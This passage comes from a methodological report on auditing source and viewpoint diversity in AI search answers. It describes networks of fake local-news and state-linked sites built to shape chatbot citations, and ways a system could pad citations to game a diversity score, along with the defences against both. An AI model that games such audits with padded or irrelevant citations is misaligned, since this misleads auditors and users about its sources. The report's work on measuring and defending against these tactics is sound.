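NPR found a similar pattern with a different set of sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes the Kalamazoo Beacon, which ChatGPT cited when asked about a congressional race in Michigan. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate. The security firm VisionHeight identified a network of 37 sites, including the Beacon and nine others that each promoted one Democrat. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo reports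 that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so it is possible for search-using models to do so.

A site with 16 stories probably succeeds because few other pages discuss a local candidate's policies in detail. Asking questions about local politics is therefore a good way for an auditor to look for such networks.

### State-linked networks

Governments use similar methods. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media to influence AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (March 2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was affecting the output of major chatbots. The network aimed more to influence chatbots than to persuade readers directly.

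The NPR experiment, which collected its data in July 2026, gave much less reason for alarm. Six chatbots corrected the false stories about three quarters of the time, and they left the stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates to search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's usually failed to correct the false story.

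The two tests used different stories, so they don't prove that chatbots have become more resistant. In the 2026 data, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did, which suggests that bad sources still matter. NPR also cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. State networks therefore seem to have the most influence on subjects that few reliable outlets cover.

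If an auditor treats outlets from different countries as dissimilar, a system can raise its similarity-adjusted diversity score by replacing a second British newspaper with a Russian state site.

### AI-generated sources

Language models have made it easy to fill a site with articles. *Synthetic Sources?* measured how many AI-generated pages search-using models cite. The researchers ran 712 queries about politics, health and the environment through the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 distinct pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

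| System | Cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

These rates are probably too low. The paper describes them as shares of all the pages each system cited, which would include pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract. Pangram also missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, although it made no errors on 200 human-written texts. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages that the systems cited, the overall figure would be about 23% instead of 16%.

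AI-generated pages are a problem for a diversity audit because they appear mostly on less cited sites, which have the most effect on a simple count of outlets. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Some AI-generated pages will be accurate material that organisations drafted with AI.

A system might spread 100 citations equally over 10 outlets and then add one citation to each of 20 mass-produced sites. The number of outlets triples from 10 to 30, while the order-2 effective number rises only from 10 to 14. A large gap between the two scores is a reason for the auditor to read a sample of the extra sites, though it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

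### Defences and their costs

**Hidden and rotating questions** protect against tuning. The auditor publishes some questions, keeps others secret and compares the scores on the two sets. Both sets should come from the same population, or a difference in difficulty could look like tuning.

Keeping the questions secret makes the audit harder for outsiders to check. One solution is for the auditor to publish a cryptographic hash of the question list before the audit, then release the questions once they are no longer in use. The hash is a short code that anyone can use to confirm that the list hasn't changed. Each round needs new questions because the provider has seen the old ones, but replacing them makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Reusing a few questions in every round helps to link the results.

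The hidden set also has to be large. With 100 public and 100 hidden questions, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 50% is about 14 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 400 questions in each set.

Grouping sites by owner is the best defence against lookalike sites. It takes little work when the owners are known, but new sites require original research. The web address of the Alaska Independent, one of the partisan publications in the NewsGuard story, was registered on 30 May 2026, less than four months before the audit appeared. A list of owners compiled that spring would not have included it. Reporters at the Juneau Independent, an unrelated newspaper, traced the site to a group called American Independent Media.

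An auditor could group sites without knowing who owns them. NPR could not establish who ran the Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, but an auditor could still treat all 37 sites in its group as one source with an unknown operator. The evidence might include shared page code, registration dates and wording. Because this method could wrongly group unrelated small newspapers that use the same web designer, the auditor should publish the evidence and also report the score without the merger.

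**Checking that citations support the text** reveals padding with irrelevant links. If 200 answers each contain 15 statements and ten links, there are 30,000 statement-link pairs to check. A model can do most of this, with people checking a sample of its judgments by hand, as with stance labels.

An answer can fail a check without any gaming. Martinez cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which only 74.5% of citations in four AI search products supported the statements they accompanied. Those systems are old, but the result shows that unsupported links can be common even when nobody is trying to raise a diversity score. A sudden increase in unsupported links after a provider learns of an audit would be stronger evidence of gaming than the rate of unsupported links alone.

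**Rerunning a question with a source removed** tests whether the source affects the answer. The auditor blocks one domain through the developer interface, repeats the question and compares the two sets of answers. Martinez considers this kind of matched comparison the ideal way to measure how much an answer draws on a source. The test could also expose relevant pages cited only as padding, which a support check would miss.

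Testing the effect of removing a source takes more runs than the other defences because answers vary even when nothing is removed. Tannenbaum found an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.33 between the pages a system cited for a prompt on one day and the next. With ten runs before and ten after removing a source, the margin of error for a change in how often an argument appears could be 44 percentage points. With 50 runs of each, it could still be about 20 points. Testing each of ten sources with ten runs, plus ten runs with nothing removed, takes 110 runs for a single question.

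The comparison can also miss a source's influence. If the auditor blocks a newspaper but the search finds a copy of the same article on another site, the answer may stay the same even though the newspaper's reporting shaped it. Because the test uses the developer interface, the results may not apply to the public product. The test is best reserved for a few questions where the auditor already suspects padding.

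**A reliability floor** gives credit only for outlets that meet a minimum standard of accuracy, so filling quotas with weak sources no longer raises the score. The auditor still has to decide how to treat unrated sites. Excluding them would remove most of the citations in many audits, including specialist sources such as a tenants' union, but accepting them would let in lookalike sites that are too new to have been rated.

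A floor also makes the score depend more on which pages a system can access. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than its ordinary search to return pages from popular websites or from educational and government institutions. A system that cites few reliable outlets may have chosen badly or had few to choose from. Comparing its citations with the reliable pages it retrieved helps show which happened.

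The floor also gives the rating company considerable influence over the result, and any errors or political slant in its ratings would carry over into the diversity score. The auditor should publish the score with and without the floor.

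## Testing whether the scores measure what they claim

A diversity score can be precise and free of gaming but still measure the wrong thing. If longer answers cite more outlets, for example, a count of outlets may mostly measure length. Social scientists use the term validity for how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, and they have spent decades measuring concepts that can't be observed directly, such as ideology and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow social scientists' methods.

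Wallach and colleagues separate disputes about a definition from disputes about the procedure that applies it. A tenants' organiser who objects that the list of viewpoints on rent control leaves out eviction is disputing the definition. If the list includes eviction but the judge model fails to detect it in the answers, the problem is in the procedure. People without technical training can argue about the definition once the auditor has written it down separately.

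| Test | Question | Example for rent control | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the score cover the concept? | Ask a tenant, a landlord and an economist what the definition leaves out | They name important views that are missing |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the concept? | Show people 100 pairs of answers and ask which has the wider range of views | Score and people agree little more than half the time |
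| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Compare the score with word counts and quality ratings | Word count predicts the score almost perfectly |
| Planted change | Does it respond to a known change? | Delete the arguments on one side | The score barely moves |

A score could pass one of these tests and fail another, so *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence. But according to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), researchers who use language models to measure social concepts mostly test convergent validity, and some test only part of what they measure. *DeepTRACE*, for example, leaves its one-sidedness labels unchecked.

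The content test has no single right result because people disagree about what diversity is for. Equal space for each side suits a deliberative model of democracy but not a critical one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues, who turned these models into metrics, left much of the work on validity for later. An auditor can at least check that a score covers what the report claims. For example, an effective number of outlets can't support a claim about disparity, which is how much the outlets differ from each other.

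A quicker check is to ask someone who knows the subject whether the results look reasonable. Leydesdorff and colleagues became suspicious of Rao-Stirling diversity partly because *Scientometrics*, a journal in their own field, ranked 70th of 86 for the diversity of the journals citing it. Such judgements can expose mistakes, but experts may also reject a correct result because it surprises them.

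An auditor can run a convergent test by comparing the score with human judgements. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score matched the judgements of five experts in 87% of pairwise comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. If an auditor tests 100 pairs and finds 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Several people should judge each pair, because a score can't reliably match people who disagree.

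A diversity score can reasonably correlate with answer length, since longer answers have room for more views. The correlation is a fault when length explains nearly all the variation in the score, as the number of patent classes did for the first version of DIV. Comparing answers of similar length helps separate breadth from length.

Human raters can also confuse diversity with quality. In pilot tests for *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020), people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets of sentences. Tevet and Berant therefore asked raters to judge quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses.

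### Planting a known change

In their main test, Tevet and Berant controlled how much replies differed in meaning. They asked people to write several replies to the same prompt, with either similar or different meanings, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both cases. One prompt asked what the speaker had missed in the first 20 minutes. A set with different meanings included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a set with similar meanings contained five versions of "not much".

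Scores based on distinct sequences of words failed to separate the two kinds of set. Scores from language models did better, and human raters did best. In an audit, a score based on vocabulary could likewise count five paraphrases of one objection to rent control as five objections. Raising a model's temperature is an easy way to produce varied text for such a test, but Tevet and Berant concluded that it mostly changes the wording.

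Newer diversity scores do fairly well on the data used to test them. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that a score based on sentence embeddings separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets with 90% accuracy on one collection. It also reports a flaw in another collection, where the low-diversity sets paraphrased unusually dramatic story endings. A score could separate those sets by measuring drama instead of diversity, so auditors should use test sets that differ only in diversity. Good results on everyday sentences also may not carry over to political topics, because opposing articles can have similar embeddings.

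To test a one-sidedness score, the auditor could take an answer with 120 words arguing for rent control, 120 arguing against it and 60 of neutral background. The auditor could then replace the opposing words with more background, 40 at a time, so that the length stays constant.

| Words for / against | Correct one-sidedness score | One-sided by *DeepTRACE*'s rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 120 / 120 | 0 | No |
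| 120 / 80 | 0.2 | No |
| 120 / 40 | 0.5 | No |
| 120 / 0 | 1 | Yes |

*DeepTRACE*'s yes-or-no rule gives the same result until the last opposing statement is removed. The auditor should run the full procedure, including the judge model, on perhaps 50 answers edited this way. Rewording the sentences while keeping their meaning should not change the score.

An auditor can test source scores on a live system by using OpenAI's developer interface to restrict a search to five domains. If the effective number of domains then exceeds five, either the filter failed or the auditor processed the links wrongly.

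### Do indicators of interdisciplinarity agree?

Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, tested whether diversity measures used in bibliometrics agree with one another, with discouraging results. They calculated 16 measures, in 23 versions, for 224 research fields, using articles published in 2010, and expected the measures to correlate strongly.

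| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy and the Brillouin index, a variant of it | 1.00 |
| Shannon entropy and the Simpson index (1 minus the HHI) | 0.86 |
| Shannon entropy and 1 minus the Gini index | 0.80 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity with two ways of measuring similarity | 0.15 |
| Simpson index and one version of Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.01 |

Nanoscience, which researchers usually consider highly interdisciplinary, ranked from 3rd to 209th depending on the index. The 3rd place came from a specialisation index whose printed formula is identical to that of the Simpson index, which ranked nanoscience 101st. Either the two calculations used different data or the paper contains a misprinted formula. Without the specialisation index, the ranks still range from 6th to 209th.

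Wang and Schneider advise policymakers to stop using these measures. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because a measure that accounts for similarity between fields measures something different from one that doesn't. The correlation of 0.15 is harder to justify, because both versions used the same references and the same Rao-Stirling formula and differed only in how the researchers calculated similarity. One version compared the fields' citation patterns, and the other counted citations between the fields. Under the second method, most pairs of fields were almost completely different, with distances between 0.95 and 1.

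Two measures can correlate highly and still rank a particular case very differently. Wang and Schneider calculated the diversity of each field's references in two ways that correlated at 0.91, but mathematics ranked 221st when they averaged the diversity of individual papers and 79th when they pooled all the field's references. They couldn't explain such differences. Each mathematics paper may cite a narrow literature that varies from paper to paper, much as a search-using model can draw on a narrow range of sources in each answer but a broad range across many answers.

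Near-perfect agreement between two scores can also be uninformative. Rao-Stirling diversity and the order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number always give the same ranking because they are two forms of one score. Digital Science's *Interdisciplinary Research*, which compared indicators, found that the choice of data and method could produce seriously inconsistent results.

Wang and Schneider also recommend publishing the usual range of each score. In one version of the Rao-Stirling score, nearly all the fields scored between 0.9 and 1, so even a score of 0.95 was within the usual range.

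### The Washington Post experiment

Even a valid citation score may not describe what readers see, since few people follow the links. In the largest experiment on this gap, the Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers to two versions of its site search between 1 October and 7 November 2024. The control group of 26,639 saw ordinary results. The other 10,922 also saw, above those results, an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles.

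In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the archive into 58 topics, then calculated the effective number of topics (order 1) in the articles that readers opened and the answers they received.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, all readers together | 44.4 | 46.4 |
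| Gini index per reader | 0.953 | 0.940 |
| Gini index, all readers together | 0.414 | 0.380 |
| Average share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by widely read topics | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader, opened articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in the last row. Readers with AI answers received a wider range of topics and had more topics in common with one another. Each reader's extra breadth came from the answers, not from the articles they opened. Readers went straight to a cited article after 14% of searches. They searched 29% more often but opened fewer articles per search.

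The method tends to make answers look broad. Lee and colleagues counted each answer as one item and averaged the topics of the articles it cited. An answer citing five articles on five different topics would have an effective number of 5 topics, while an article on one topic would have 1. The researchers also compared readers using two randomly chosen items each and found a similar increase, from 3.71 to 4.67. This check accounts for the number of items but not for the averaging within each answer.

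Other checks changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The increase per reader was 0.32 topics when the researchers refitted the topic model and 4.22 when they estimated topics from the answers' text. The main estimate of 0.97 topics is therefore much less certain than its confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.08 suggests.

The per-reader comparison also covers only people who received at least two articles or answers, 30% of the control group and 61% of the other group, so the two sets of readers may differ in ways that random assignment doesn't correct. The researchers did not preregister their comparisons. The records cover what the site displayed, not what people read or understood.

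More fundamentally, all the articles came from the same publisher, so the experiment couldn't measure outlet diversity. It didn't measure viewpoints either. A reader could receive articles on six topics instead of five and still see only one side of each. Lee and colleagues note that services such as Perplexity could cover a broader range of topics while drawing on a narrow selection of publishers.

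*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on searches for live events, found the opposite pattern. People who used an AI chat searched an average of 1.10 of three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for people who used filters and 1.62 for people who used a hybrid interface. The Post added answers to its usual results instead of replacing them, which may partly explain the difference. The measures also differed, since the live-events experiment counted the categories people searched and the Post study counted the topics they received.

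### What readers prefer, learn and believe

Users don't seem to reward a better mix of sources. Yang analysed 1,534 comparisons in Search Arena in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Longer answers tended to win, but neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news was significantly linked to users' choices. A small effect could have gone undetected, and most of the questions weren't political. Even so, an auditor shouldn't use user satisfaction as evidence that a diversity score is valid.

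Citations can also raise readers' trust without informing them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews for qualities including accuracy, bias and completeness. Aral and colleagues report in their review of the evidence that reference links increased trust even when the links were wrong or invented. They also cite experiments in which people sought and read a narrower range of views with a language model than with conventional search.

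The text of an AI answer can influence users even when the links beside it are balanced. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) used mock search pages on four disputed health subjects, including raw milk and water fluoridation. Each subject had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. The summaries still influenced users' attitudes, an effect that an audit of the links alone would miss.

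The most direct evidence that broader results change beliefs comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In two of them, the researchers built their own search engine and AI chatbot and found that broader results could encourage people to update their beliefs. Prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches had limited effect.

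A slanted answer can change people's beliefs without making them better informed. A better test of a viewpoint score than belief change would be to randomly give people high- or low-scoring answers about rent control, then ask them to list the main arguments on each side. If the score is valid, people who read the high-scoring answers should list more of them. The study of AI summaries had a planned sample of 400 people per group, chosen to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is a reasonable starting point for this test.

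### Reporting results under several choices

Since reasonable measures can give conflicting results, Wang and Schneider recommend sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation under different choices. For a diversity audit, the main choices are the unit, the score and the baseline.

Two invented systems, J and K, each give 100 citations in answers about rent control. J cites ten outlets ten times each, and three of them have the same owner. K cites one outlet 40 times and 12 others five times each, all with different owners. Of the pages J cites, 50% are for rent control, 30% are against it and 20% are neither. For K, the shares are 65%, 20% and 15%. The table uses the four baselines from the earlier example and measures balance by total variation distance, so a lower distance is better.

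| Measure | J | K | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of outlets, order 1 | 10 | 8.7 | J |
| Effective number of outlets, order 2 | 10 | 5.3 | J |
| Effective number of owners, order 1 | 7.2 | 8.7 | K |
| Effective number of owners, order 2 | 6.3 | 5.3 | J |
| Distance from equal thirds | 0.17 | 0.32 | J |
| Distance from search pool | 0.10 | 0.05 | K |
| Distance from public opinion | 0.15 | 0.25 | J |
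| Distance from expert opinion | 0.30 | 0.15 | K |

J has the better result in five of the eight rows, but the rows aren't independent. Adding scores at higher orders would give J more wins without adding much information. Averaging the rows would be worse because it would hide why the results differ.

The auditor can say that J spreads its citations more evenly over outlets than K does at both orders. When citations are grouped by owner, the result depends on how much weight the score gives to rarely cited sources. Which of the two is more balanced depends on the baseline. Because the proposition is empirical, there is more reason to use the expert baseline, and K is closer to it.

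The published plan should name one main combination of choices and list the alternatives. Each row also needs a bootstrap interval for the difference between J and K.
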